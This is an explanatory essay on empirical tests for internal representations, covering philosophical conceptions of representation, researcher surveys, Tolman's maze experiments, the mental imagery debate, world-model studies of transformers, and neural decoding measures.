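# Empirical tests for internal representations, and what they presuppose

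## What is an internal representation?

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something, usually something outside the system, and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Neuroscientists appeal to such states to explain how animals perceive, remember and find their way. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition, appeal to them to explain how the programs arrive at their outputs. To support their claims, both groups record activity inside the system, try to predict from it what the system is looking at or where it is, and sometimes change the activity to see whether behaviour changes too.

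How much such an experiment shows depends on what the experimenter means by "represents". The essay *What are we talking about?* describes uses of the word ranging from a neural response that merely correlates with a stimulus to a model of the world that the brain can run without input from the senses. Its writers admit to holding opposing views on the matter.

### From responding to representing

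A rat has learned to find food in a maze, and for a week the food has been at the end of the left arm. An experimenter records from the rat's hippocampus, a region deep in the brain that contains neurons called place cells, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in a particular spot. The firing changes as the rat moves, so the rat's brain responds to the maze. This is a modest causal claim, since the temperature of the rat's paws also responds to the maze if the floor is cold.

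"The rat's brain represents the maze" is a stronger claim. Suppose the experimenter moves the food to the right arm overnight, and the next morning the rat runs left. We can give the whole causal story in terms of responses alone. The sights and smells of the start box, together with the changes that a week of training left in the brain, produced some firing, and the firing produced a left turn. None of these events is described as a mistake. A representational account adds that a state of the rat's brain stood for food on the left, and that the rat wasted its trip because this state was inaccurate. The state also concerns food that is not acting on the rat's senses at the time. Whether the rat's behaviour requires this addition is contested.

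*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, uses "internal state" as a neutral name for whatever a researcher measures inside a system, whether or not it turns out to be a representation. If it is one, philosophers call the physical state the vehicle and what it is about the content. In the rat, the vehicle might be a brief pattern of firing, and the content might be that food lies at the end of the left arm. The vehicle and the content have different properties. The firing has a rate and a position in the skull, but it doesn't have to be on the left to represent something on the left, just as the word "left" doesn't.

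Carrying information is a statistical relation. An internal state *r* carries information about a feature of the world *x* when the two are statistically dependent, so that knowing *r* changes the probabilities of *x*:

P(*x* | *r*) ≠ P(*x*), for at least some values of *x* and *r*.

If a rat is equally likely to be in any of a maze's ten sections, and a burst from one place cell raises the probability that it is in section four from 10% to 80%, the cell's firing carries information about the rat's position. The rat's position carries exactly as much information about the firing, yet nobody thinks that the position represents the rat's neurons. So representation in the full sense must involve something besides information.

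One candidate for the missing ingredient is use, meaning the causal role that an internal state has in later processing or behaviour by way of the information it carries. Effects that don't depend on that information don't count. Baker and colleagues give the example of a frog that snaps at passing prey. A stroke or random noise in the brain could disturb the snapping without having any content. If an experimenter stimulated just the right neurons and the frog snapped at a worm that was not there, the effect would come about through the content.

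Finally, a state misrepresents something when it is false about that thing. The rat's internal state on the morning after the move is an example if it was about where the food is now. If it was only about where the food was during training, the state was accurate and the rat relied on an old record. We therefore have to know what the state is about before we can call the run to the left a misrepresentation, and that is hard to determine.

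### States of an artificial network

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. A layer's activations in response to one picture or sentence are therefore the counterpart of the rat's firing pattern at one moment. According to *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), early layers of vision networks detect edges and textures, and deeper layers recognise objects and scenes. In large language models, which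 learn to predict text, some units become active for geographic names and others for expressions of time. Researchers can inspect and alter any activation in a network, whereas neuroscientists cannot do this for every neuron in a rat. Even with this access, finding that a unit responds to something does not establish that the unit represents it.

### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues sort existing research into three conceptions of representation rather than looking for the one correct definition. They say that each conception serves its own kind of project and that none is better than the others overall.

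On the most permissive conception, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, as long as the dependence is not spurious. A person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and the activations in a network's middle layers represent the input because they are a function of it. Many machine-learning researchers use the term this way, which lets them compare the mathematical properties of internal states without first settling a philosophical question. However, this conception does not allow for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues describe a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image and then reaches to the wrong side of an object. A natural explanation is that the person's visual system misrepresents where things are. A purely informational conception cannot support this explanation, because the person's internal states depend on the visual scene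 as reliably as anyone else's and carry as much information about it.

A more demanding conception requires that the information could help the system. The information must bear on the system's goals and be in a format that some later stage could use. Researchers usually use linear decodability as a proxy for a usable format. A feature is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of the activity recovers it. The visual system shows why format matters. The retina's output contains information about which object is in view, and later stages can preserve or lose that information but cannot add to it. They can, however, change its format. In the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system, a simple weighted sum recovers properties of objects that it could not recover from the retina. A conception that considered only the amount of information would miss this contribution by the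 intervening stages.

However, whether information is usable depends on who or what is using it. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which anyone with the key can read. The owner's brain can extract objects from retinal signals, so a researcher who calls the retinal format unusable is assuming something about which decoders count.

The remaining conception requires that the system actually use the information. Suppose that some neurons in the rat carry detailed information about the texture of the maze walls, in a format that a weighted sum can read. On the informational conception, these neurons represent wall texture. Texture matters a great deal to a rat looking for a place to climb out, but not to one heading for the food. If an experimenter silences the neurons while the rat is heading for the food and it runs exactly as before, the rat was not using them for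 that task. A researcher who requires use will then say that the neurons represented nothing in that task.

Experiments on motion perception use this distinction. A subject watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of the nervous system may carry potentially helpful information about the directions of single dots or clusters, but only some of that information may feed into the judgement. Neuroscientists single out the middle temporal area (MT) partly because interventions there change a monkey's judgements of direction. If interventions on some other region had no discernible effect on those judgements, its activity would not count as a used representation of direction, even if a researcher could accurately predict the direction from it.

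Requiring that a representation be used also has drawbacks. Someone who has memorised a sentence in a foreign language by sound alone has a stored pattern that does not yet help them understand or answer anybody, though it may once they learn the language. A definition that requires use does not count the pattern as a representation until then, so it is poorly suited to studying how people learn. Causal influence is also hard to measure in a brain, because stimulation and silencing tend to affect whole regions at once.

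Researchers sometimes think of representation in one way and publish claims based on another. At a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark both conceptions on a grid. Some visitors thought of a representation as something the system uses but published claims only about what the system could use. Others thought of it as something the system could use but published claims only about information. Nobody reported publishing with a stronger conception than the one they held. The organisers acknowledge that a sticker poll at one poster is weak evidence, but the pattern is a reason to check whether the word "represents" in a paper implies more than the measurements support.

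### What researchers mean by the word

Two surveys asked the question more systematically. For *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) e-mailed researchers who had published on place cells or multivariate pattern analysis, two fields where the term "representation" is very common. In multivariate pattern analysis, researchers train a statistical classifier to identify from a brain scan what a person is perceiving. The e-mail asked for an intuitive definition of representation, and whether one can measure it, by what measure, and in what unit, from single cells to networks. Of the 266 researchers contacted, 102 answered.

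Almost every respondent defined representation differently. All but one agreed that it involves something neural and something in the environment, and Vilarroya thinks most would accept a minimal definition on which the neural activity stands for the environmental feature. But they described this relation in very different words. Some wrote that the activity "points to" the feature, others that it carries information about it, encodes it, or maps and mirrors it. One author wrote, "We don't know how the brain represents." Vilarroya warns against treating each choice of verb as a theory, which seems right for quick replies to an e-mail.

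People may define a word differently from how they use it. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) therefore gave researchers fictional experiments with recordings from the fusiform face area, a patch of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. Participants rated six statements from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"): that the activity represents the stimulus, is about it, identifies it, responds to it, processes it, or carries information about it. Favela and Machery recruited participants by e-mail and through blogs, mailing lists and social media, and 736 people completed the survey. After exclusions, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

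Nearly all the researchers surveyed said yes when asked directly whether cognition involves representations. They were less sure about a particular case, a brain area that responds to faces. The neuroscientists and psychologists accepted that the area responds to faces, processes them and carries information about them, but on whether it represents them, the average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". Answers clustered around that midpoint rather than splitting between agreement and disagreement.

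Favela and Machery also varied the scenarios, to see what would tip the balance:

| What the scenario varied | Effect on willingness to say "represents" |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | Very little difference |
| A response to faces alone, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more when the response was to faces alone; no significant effect among neuroscientists |
| A mere correlation, or a role in a wider network for recognising faces | No detectable difference |

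The most surprising result is that mentioning a role in the wider network made no detectable difference, since such a role is roughly what the conception of representation as use requires. In a further scenario, the face area responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject the statement that it misrepresented the house, and philosophers were less inclined to reject it. Favela and Machery find this troubling because philosophers largely agree that whatever can represent can also misrepresent. Smoke is only a natural sign of fire because it carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it. If researchers will not speak of misrepresentation, their concept of representation may not distinguish representations from natural signs.

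That inference is the weakest part of the study. A scientist may want to know more about a brain area before attributing an error to it, and Favela and Machery concede in the online discussion of *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"* (2024) that their data cannot exclude this. The main result is open to a similar doubt, since a respondent with a clear concept might choose the midpoint because a short vignette leaves out information she needs. The sample was also limited. Close to nine in ten of the neuroscientists and psychologists were in the United States, and the recruiters left out computer scientists, so the survey does not show how people who study artificial networks use the word.

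Richmond (2023), in a commentary on *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, accepts the finding and calls it important, but denies that it obliges scientists to reform the concept or drop it. Scientists can model traffic as a fluid without deciding whether it is one, because the concept of a fluid is useful for the equations it supplies. The concept of representation could likewise be useful in neuroscience without dividing brain activity into representations and everything else. This is a good reason to keep the concept despite the survey. It helps less with testing for representations, because a test needs a criterion that some internal states meet and others fail, and the surveys suggest that researchers have not settled on one.

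The uncertainty about the word reflects a dispute about whether internal states have content and, if so, what kind of fact that is. Naturalists hold that content is real and rests on non-mental facts such as causes and functions. Their view fits the hope, which *Mental Representation* attributes to most contemporary philosophers of mind, that natural science can explain everything mental. Dualists about content agree that it is real but deny that non-mental facts can explain it, either because meaning itself resists such explanation or because meaning depends on consciousness, which resists it. Eliminativists hold that internal states have no content and that science should explain all behaviour, including the rat's run to the left arm, without it. Pragmatists hold that ascribing content is useful for explanation but records no further fact about the system. The philosopher Frances Egan has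 a similar view. As Mace and Roskies explain in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, she regards content as a gloss that the scientist adds from outside the theory.

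## Can behaviour alone reveal internal representations?

Behaviour can be good evidence that a system keeps some internal record of its surroundings, but it is much weaker evidence of what the record contains and what form it takes.

We usually infer an internal representation when an animal or person does something that neither present stimuli nor past rewards seem to explain. Suppose a dog watches its owner hide a ball behind one of three trees, spends ten minutes indoors, and then runs straight to the right tree. It cannot see the ball and has never found one there before. Something inside the dog seems to have preserved the ball's location, so we propose an internal state that stood in for the ball while it was out of sight.

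Aizawa, in *The Evidence for Representations*, calls such reasoning abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence. He defends it against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who complained, "We evidently construct the ideas at will from the behavior to be explained." Skinner had a point, because if a psychologist may credit the dog with whatever internal state would produce the run, no behaviour could count against the proposal. The run is evidence for a representation only if it would be less likely under the rival explanations, such as that the dog smelled the ball or always tries that tree first. The inference therefore assumes that the list of rivals is fair, and running the same test on more dogs does not check this assumption.

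### Tolman's rats

Edward Tolman spent much of his career opposing the view that a rat in a maze learns only which responses to make to which stimuli. In *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930), Tolman and Honzik sent hungry rats through a maze of fourteen junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day onwards. Until then the third group made many errors, but almost immediately afterwards it did about as well as the group that had found food all along. If rewards build up the correct responses gradually, one or two meals should not have improved the rats' performance so much. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the maze without food, which psychologists call latent learning, and began to use what they knew once they had a reason to.

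Behaviourists replied that the early runs did bring a reward, because the experimenter took the rat out of the maze when it reached the end. The rats that never found food also improved a little, which fits this reply. Even if the rats did learn without reward, they may have learned only the order of the corners. A rat with a map could also work out a route it had never taken.

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested for this ability in 1946, in an experiment that Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reconstruct in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*. The rats learned to cross a platform and follow a long path with several right-angled turns to a food box. A lamp behind the box was the only light in the room. The experimenters then removed the box, blocked the path and added eighteen straight paths radiating from the platform. One of them, path 6, led almost exactly to where the food had been. Of the 53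 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took path 6, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Tolman took this as evidence of what he called a cognitive map.

The best-known objection is that the rats may have walked towards the lamp. The original experiment cannot rule this out, but when later experimenters moved the lamp, their rats mostly ignored it, which weakens the objection. The scoring is also a problem. The rats explored for about three and a half minutes on average before choosing a path. If a rat chose one of the six leftmost paths, which led away from the food, the experimenters excluded that choice and counted its second one instead.

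Replication has been a more serious difficulty. Duvelle and Grieves found 13 published studies, including the original, with 47 experiments in total. Subjects preferred the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred the paths next to the blocked one, as we would expect of an animal that has learned to leave the platform in a certain direction and repeats that response as closely as it can. In another 26% they had no preference.

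An animal can also find a shortcut without a map, by keeping a running sum of its own movements and using it to work out the direct line to the food. In one study, four blind rats, which could not have used the lamp or any other visual landmark, preferred the shortcut. But a running sum accumulates errors, so rats relying on one should sometimes choose the neighbouring paths too, and Tolman's rats chose those less often than chance. Even if the rats did use a running sum instead of a map, they would still be using a representation. The sum would be an internal state that carries information about where the food is and guides the animal there, which meets the demanding conception of representation that Baker and colleagues base on use.

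Failing the test also proves little. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson tested people in a virtual version of the maze. According to Duvelle and Grieves, the group that took the shortcut most often was no better than the other groups at pointing to the goal afterwards. Participants also drew reasonably accurate plans of the maze whether or not they had found the shortcut, so those who missed it apparently knew the layout but did not act on it. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the maze is a poor test for cognitive maps, but say the wider case for such maps rests on other evidence, much of it from recordings of neurons.

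### Turning and scanning mental images

Experiments on people can use response times as well as choices. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed participants pairs of drawings of objects, each made of ten cubes joined in a line with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same object at different orientations, and the other half showed an object and its mirror image, which no rotation could make match. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

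For matching pairs, the average response time rose linearly with the angle between the two orientations, from about one second at 0° to more than four seconds at 180°. Each extra degree added about 17 milliseconds (roughly 60° per second), whether the rotation was in the plane of the page or in depth. Neither the drawings nor past rewards explain why a larger angle should take proportionally longer. The natural explanation is that participants rotated an internal representation of one object until it matched the other.

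Stephen Kosslyn went further and argued that mental images are picture-like, in that their parts correspond to parts of the object and distances within them correspond to distances on the object. In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (1978), Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser had people memorise a map of a fictional island and then imagine it. Participants focused on one landmark, heard the name of another and mentally scanned across to it. Scanning took longer when the landmarks were farther apart on the map.

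Zenon Pylyshyn thought that mental images are more like descriptions than pictures, and that people in imagery experiments draw on what they know about seeing. A participant asked to imagine scanning an island knows that her eyes would take longer to cross a longer distance, so she takes longer. The delay would then reflect her beliefs rather than the format of her image. In *The Imagery Debate* (1981), Pylyshyn reported that the effect of distance disappeared when participants imagined a light going off at one place and another coming on elsewhere.

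Finke and Pinker (1982), in *Spontaneous Imagery Scanning in Mental Extrapolation*, tried to avoid prompting participants to pretend they were scanning an image. They showed people a pattern of dots, removed it, and then showed an arrow. Participants judged whether the arrow pointed to a place where a dot had been. Nobody told them to imagine or scan anything, yet they took longer when the dot had been farther from the arrow. This is a good answer to the objection that participants merely followed instructions, but it does not establish that the mental image was a picture.

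### Anderson's argument

Anderson (1978), in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, explained why experiments like these were unlikely to settle the matter. We can predict behaviour from a format only if we also specify the processes that put information into it, change that information and produce a response. If one combination of format and processes fits the data, we can change the format and then adjust the processes so that the new combination fits equally well.

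The construction is simple. Suppose that a theory encodes a stimulus *s* as an internal state *E*(*s*), transforms the state by a process *T*, and converts the result to a response by a process *R*. The predicted response is *R*(*T*(*E*(*s*))). Now take any other format whose states correspond one to one with the states of the first. Let *f* translate from the old format to the new one, and let *f*⁻¹ translate back. A rival theory can use these processes:

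- *E*′(*s*) = *f*(*E*(*s*))
- *T*′(*x*) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*x*)))
- *R*′(*x*) = *R*(*f*⁻¹(*x*))

When we apply the second theory's functions in order, each *f*⁻¹ cancels the *f* before it, so both theories predict the same response, *R*(*T*(*E*(*s*))), to every stimulus *s*.

For example, suppose people must mentally turn a tilted letter upright before judging whether it is mirror-reversed. The tilt is 45°, 90°, 135° or 180° clockwise. In a picture-like theory, the mind represents the tilt with a ring of eight cells, numbered clockwise from 0 at the top, and a mark in the cell that the letter's top points towards. The process moves the mark back one cell at a time until it reaches the top. In a description-like theory, the mind stores only a number from 0 to 7. Translating 3 into the ring format gives cell 3, moving the mark back gives cell 2, and translating back gives the number 2, so the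 compensating process is to subtract one. If each step takes 0.75 seconds and everything else takes one second, the predictions are as follows.

| Format | Process | 45° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of cells | Move the mark one cell at a time | 1.75 s | 2.5 s | 4 s |
| Number | Subtract one at a time | 1.75 s | 2.5 s | 4 s |
| Ring of cells | Move the mark to the top in one step | 1.75 s | 1.75 s | 1.75 s |
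| Number | Replace the number with 0 in one step | 1.75 s | 1.75 s | 1.75 s |

A rising line like Shepard and Metzler's rules out the last two rows. It shows that the process goes through intermediate steps, but it is consistent with both formats.

Critics, including Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth, replied in 1979 that the construction guarantees the same responses but not the same speed. A system that translated into the old format, applied the old process and translated back would need extra time and would still be using the old format. To match the times, the rival needs a direct process in the new format that happens to take the right time for every stimulus. Subtracting one is such a process in the toy example, but there may be no remotely plausible one for a complicated object.

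Simplicity also narrows the choice. Subtracting four is no harder in itself than subtracting one, so the number theory has to stipulate that the system works in small steps. The picture theory has a similar problem, because a computer can redraw a picture at any angle without passing through the angles in between. Either theory explains the slope only if it adds a limit on which processes the system can carry out. Inferring a particular format from behaviour assumes such a limit, which needs evidence other than the response times it is supposed to explain.

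Anderson himself allowed that physiological data could decide the question. In *Mental Rotation of the Neuronal Population Vector* (1989), Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of a monkey that had to move its arm at 90° to the direction of a light. Before the movement, the direction decoded from the neurons turned gradually from the light towards the correct direction. This is evidence for intermediate steps, though a numerical code could also go through them. A 1995 brain-imaging study by Kosslyn and colleagues bears more directly on the question of format. When people imagined larger objects, activity in their primary visual cortex shifted, much as it does when they see larger objects. Neighbouring points in this area respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, so the shift is what we would expect if imagery had a picture-like format. Pylyshyn replied that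 activity in a map-like area does not show that imagery depends on the map.

### Maps inferred from taxi rides

Researchers have applied the same kind of inference to artificial networks. There they look for what is often called a world model, an internal record of how a domain is laid out and how it changes with each action. A test called CogEval used Tolman's tasks to test whether language models could find routes, shortcuts and detours. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the leading models of 2023, including GPT-4, invented routes and got caught in loops. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

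Researchers can run a behavioural test on a small network and then look inside it to check the inference. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction in taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride listed an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. Some networks were trained only on shortest routes and others on random walks through the streets. Nearly every direction they predicted was a legal turn.

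That is weaker evidence of a map than it sounds. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which two players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for a thousand. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. They therefore used a stricter test, which compares two rides that reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal for both rides, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones for both. On a scale where a true map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

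Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The result contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether the network had the right map but made occasional mistakes in following it, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. When they forced the shortest-route network to take an unlikely but legal turn at just 1% of steps, its share of valid rides fell from 99% to 66%. The random-walk network did far better, but it completed only about half its rides when they forced such turns at 75% of steps. They concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

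For the random-walk network, this conclusion now looks wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy. They then altered the activations to move the taxi, in effect, to a different intersection next to its destination. The network chose the right turn for the new location in 93% of 200 test cases, and in none of them without the change. They also re-examined 146 pairs of rides from the stricter test, including 94 that had failed it. In every pair, the activations indicated the correct shared intersection for both rides.

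Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to how the network tracks its position. Its codes for several thousand intersections overlap. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens and the network can mistake one intersection for another. Vafa and colleagues had controlled for random mistakes, but these mistakes were systematic, so the rival explanations they considered did not include the real one. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal, success on detours rose from 63% to 72%, though many of the failures on that test remained.

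The conclusion about the shortest-route networks has held up better. By the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% to 17% of the intersections in networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. Even these networks contained an internal compass that pointed towards the destination and influenced their turns. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) similarly found that, in simple grids, a network trained on random exploration developed a map-like code, while networks trained to find the best route kept relying on the sequence of directions.

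### Orbits and the choice of rivals

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested a different kind of behaviour in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on one task, then gave it a few examples of a new task that depends on the same underlying facts. How the network generalises from so few examples should reveal what it has learned, much as Tolman hoped that an unfamiliar set of paths would reveal what his rats had learned.

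One network, trained on ten million simulated solar systems, learned to predict the positions of planets almost perfectly. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should then have easily learned the gravitational force on a planet, which is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² for two masses at a distance *r*. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the force and searched for the formula that best described its new predictions. They got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

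A related experiment used the board game Othello. After further training to report the board, a network often reported one that had some squares wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The network had apparently kept enough of the position to choose its next move. A test that looked only at legal moves would have missed the errors in the reported board.

The orbit result is strong evidence that the network did not generalise by Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had no model of orbits, because other models predict orbits too. Kepler, for example, described each orbit as an ellipse decades before Newton explained it by a force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first found that the original network encoded position poorly, which would make distances and therefore forces hard to compute. They then trained their own networks on exact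 coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use.

When a network could use only the last two positions, a weighted sum of its activations recovered the gravitational force almost perfectly (*R*² ≈ 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). When a network could use a hundred, a weighted sum recovered the force less accurately (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998). Liu and colleagues conclude that the first network computes forces and the second fits an ellipse. They rely on decoding alone, and 0.9 is still a fairly good fit, so the contrast is less clear than their labels "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" imply. The network they call Keplerian predicted orbits more accurately, so its accuracy would not have shown whether it had found Newton's law.

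Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the researcher to name a candidate world model in advance. A researcher who tested only for Newton's law could easily conclude that Liu and colleagues' long-memory network had no systematic model of orbits, although its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse.

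## What does successful decoding show?

Successful decoding shows that an internal state carries information about some feature of the world. It is weaker evidence that the state represents the feature, because a fitted decoder can rely on differences in activity that the system never uses. Much of the evidence for internal models in artificial networks comes from decoding, including Liu and colleagues' evidence about orbits.

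### Training and testing a decoder

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether activity in the primary visual cortex (V1) differs when a person sees stripes tilted to the left and stripes tilted to the right. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain the procedure with an experiment of this sort. The person lies in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity and gives one reading for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. The researcher shows one pattern or the other on each of many trials and keeps the readings from V1. If she has 200 voxels, each trial yields 200 numbers, *r*₁ to *r*₂₀₀. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the products:

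score = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₂₀₀*r*₂₀₀ + *b*

A positive score counts as "left" and a negative one as "right". Fitting the classifier means finding weights and a constant *b* that give the correct answer as often as possible.

With more voxels than trials, some set of weights will usually separate the trials perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels at random. She therefore fits the classifier to part of the data and counts its correct predictions on the rest. She repeats this with a different part held out each time and averages the results. If half the trials show each pattern, guessing gets 50% right, so she tests whether the average is further above 50% than chance would explain. If 80% of the trials showed the left pattern, a classifier that always predicted "left" would score 80%, so she would have to compare the average with 80% instead.

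Held-out data protect against accidents of particular trials, but not against a difference that runs through the whole experiment. If the left pattern was always slightly brighter, the classifier could use brightness and still succeed on the held-out trials. A better design changes something between training and testing. In *Neural representation of phonological wordform in temporal cortex*, Sorensen, Avcu and colleagues (2024) looked for activity that distinguishes whole spoken words and not just the sounds in them. They recorded electrical and magnetic signals from the brains of twenty listeners. Some classifiers learned to tell "pick" from "tote", and others learned to tell the nonwords "pid" and "tobe" apart. Both kinds then had to tell "pig" from "toad", which were not in the training data. "Pid" shares sounds with "pig" just as "pick" does, so if only the classifiers trained on words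 succeeded, shared sounds could not explain it.

Decoding is more sensitive than the older practice of averaging a region's activity, because averaging discards the pattern across voxels. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which Haxby and colleagues left the fusiform face area out of the analysis and still found information about faces in the surrounding cortex.

### Encoding models, similarity matrices and probes

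An encoding model predicts neural activity from the stimulus, the reverse of decoding. For a neuron in V1, the model might be a tuning curve, which gives the expected firing rate for each orientation. The researcher fits the curve to some trials and measures how much of the variation in firing it predicts on others. She can then add another feature, such as contrast, and see whether the predictions improve.

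Representational similarity analysis compares the responses to different stimuli rather than predicting anything from them. The researcher calculates how much the response to each stimulus differs from the response to every other, usually as 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two patterns of activity. Sixty apples, half of them ripe, give a table with 1,770 distinct pairs. If the responses to a ripe and an unripe apple typically differ more than the responses to two ripe ones, the activity carries information about ripeness. Because the table contains only relations among stimuli, researchers can compare a table from a human brain with one from a monkey or an artificial network without matching neurons to units. However, they usually average the responses over repeated presentations first. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of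 representation in neuroscience* that averaging removes much of the variation unrelated to the stimulus, so the table gives little information about how large that variation is.

In artificial networks, the decoder is usually a probe. In *Probing Classifiers* (2022), Belinkov writes the network as a function *f* from an input *x* to an output, and the activations at layer *l* as *f*ₗ(*x*). A probe *g* takes *f*ₗ(*x*) and predicts a property *z*. For example, *f* might judge whether a review is favourable while *g* predicts whether each word in it is a noun or a verb. The researcher trains *g* while keeping the weights of *f* fixed. She has the exact activations, so the difficulties with blood oxygen don't arise, but her result still depends on the probe, property and examples she chooses.

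### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

Pohl and colleagues sort the findings that neuroscientists offer as evidence of representation by the relation each one establishes. One such relation is use, which they call functionality and define in causal terms. They define the rest with information theory. Let *s* be the feature of interest, *r* the neural response and *n* any other feature. The entropy *H*(*s*) measures our uncertainty about *s*:

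*H*(*s*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. *H*(*s* | *r*) is the uncertainty about *s* that remains on average once we know *r*, and the mutual information *I*(*s*; *r*) is the reduction, *H*(*s*) − *H*(*s* | *r*). The measures are:

- Sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*)
- Specificity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*)
- Invariance to *n* = 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* | *s*) / *H*(*r* | *s*)
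- Conditional sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r* | *n*) / *H*(*s* | *n*)

All four measures run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is high when we can infer the feature *s* from the response, and specificity is high when we can infer the response from *s*. A neuron that fires for any ripe fruit but also whenever the animal is startled could have high sensitivity to ripeness and low specificity. Invariance is high when the other feature, *n*, makes no further difference to the response once we know *s*. Conditional sensitivity measures how much the response tells us about *s* among cases with the same *n*.

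Pohl and colleagues illustrate the measures with a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. We can put numbers on their example. Suppose that half the apples are ripe and half are red, and that ripeness and colour agree in 80% of them, so that most ripe apples are red and most unripe ones green. Some neurons copy colour exactly, firing for red and staying silent for green. Before we look at the neurons, our uncertainty about ripeness is 1 bit. If they fire, the apple is 80% likely to be ripe, and the remaining uncertainty is

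−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

The same is true if they stay silent. The neurons therefore carry about 0.28 bits of information about ripeness, and their sensitivity to ripeness is 0.28. A decoder would identify ripe apples with 80% accuracy, well above chance. But the neurons fire for every red apple, so their activity can't be used to pick out the ripe ones among them. The same holds among the green apples, so conditional sensitivity is 0.

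Now compare neurons that do respond to ripeness, but wrongly in 20% of cases, whatever the colour.

| | Neurons that copy colour | Neurons that track ripeness with 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best decoder of ripeness | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity to ripeness | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Specificity to ripeness | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Invariance to colour | 0 | 1 |
| Sensitivity to ripeness with colour held fixed | 0 | 0.25 |

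An experimenter who measured only decoding accuracy could not tell these neurons apart. To control for colour, she must first recognise it as a possible confound. If ripeness and colour agreed in every apple, *H*(*s* | *n*) would be 0, the last measure would be undefined, and she could not determine from any recording made with those apples whether a neuron encoded ripeness or colour. To separate the two, Pohl and colleagues recommend using a species that can be green when ripe.

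The values also depend on the choice of stimuli. If ripeness and colour agreed in 95% of the apples, the colour-copying neurons' sensitivity to ripeness would be 0.71, even though nothing in the brain had changed.

Researchers rarely know the true probabilities, so they estimate sensitivity from a decoder's performance. If the decoder gives a probability for each possible answer, its log loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The best decoder of the colour-copying neurons gives its answer a probability of 0.8 and has a loss of 0.72 bits, which gives the correct sensitivity of 0.28. A decoder that gave the same answers with a probability of 0.99 would also be right 80% of the time, but its loss would be about 1.34 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit we would get by ignoring the neurons. A badly fitted decoder makes the response look less informative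 than it is, so a decoder's performance gives only a lower bound on sensitivity. A decoder may also recover one feature better than another because it suits that feature better.

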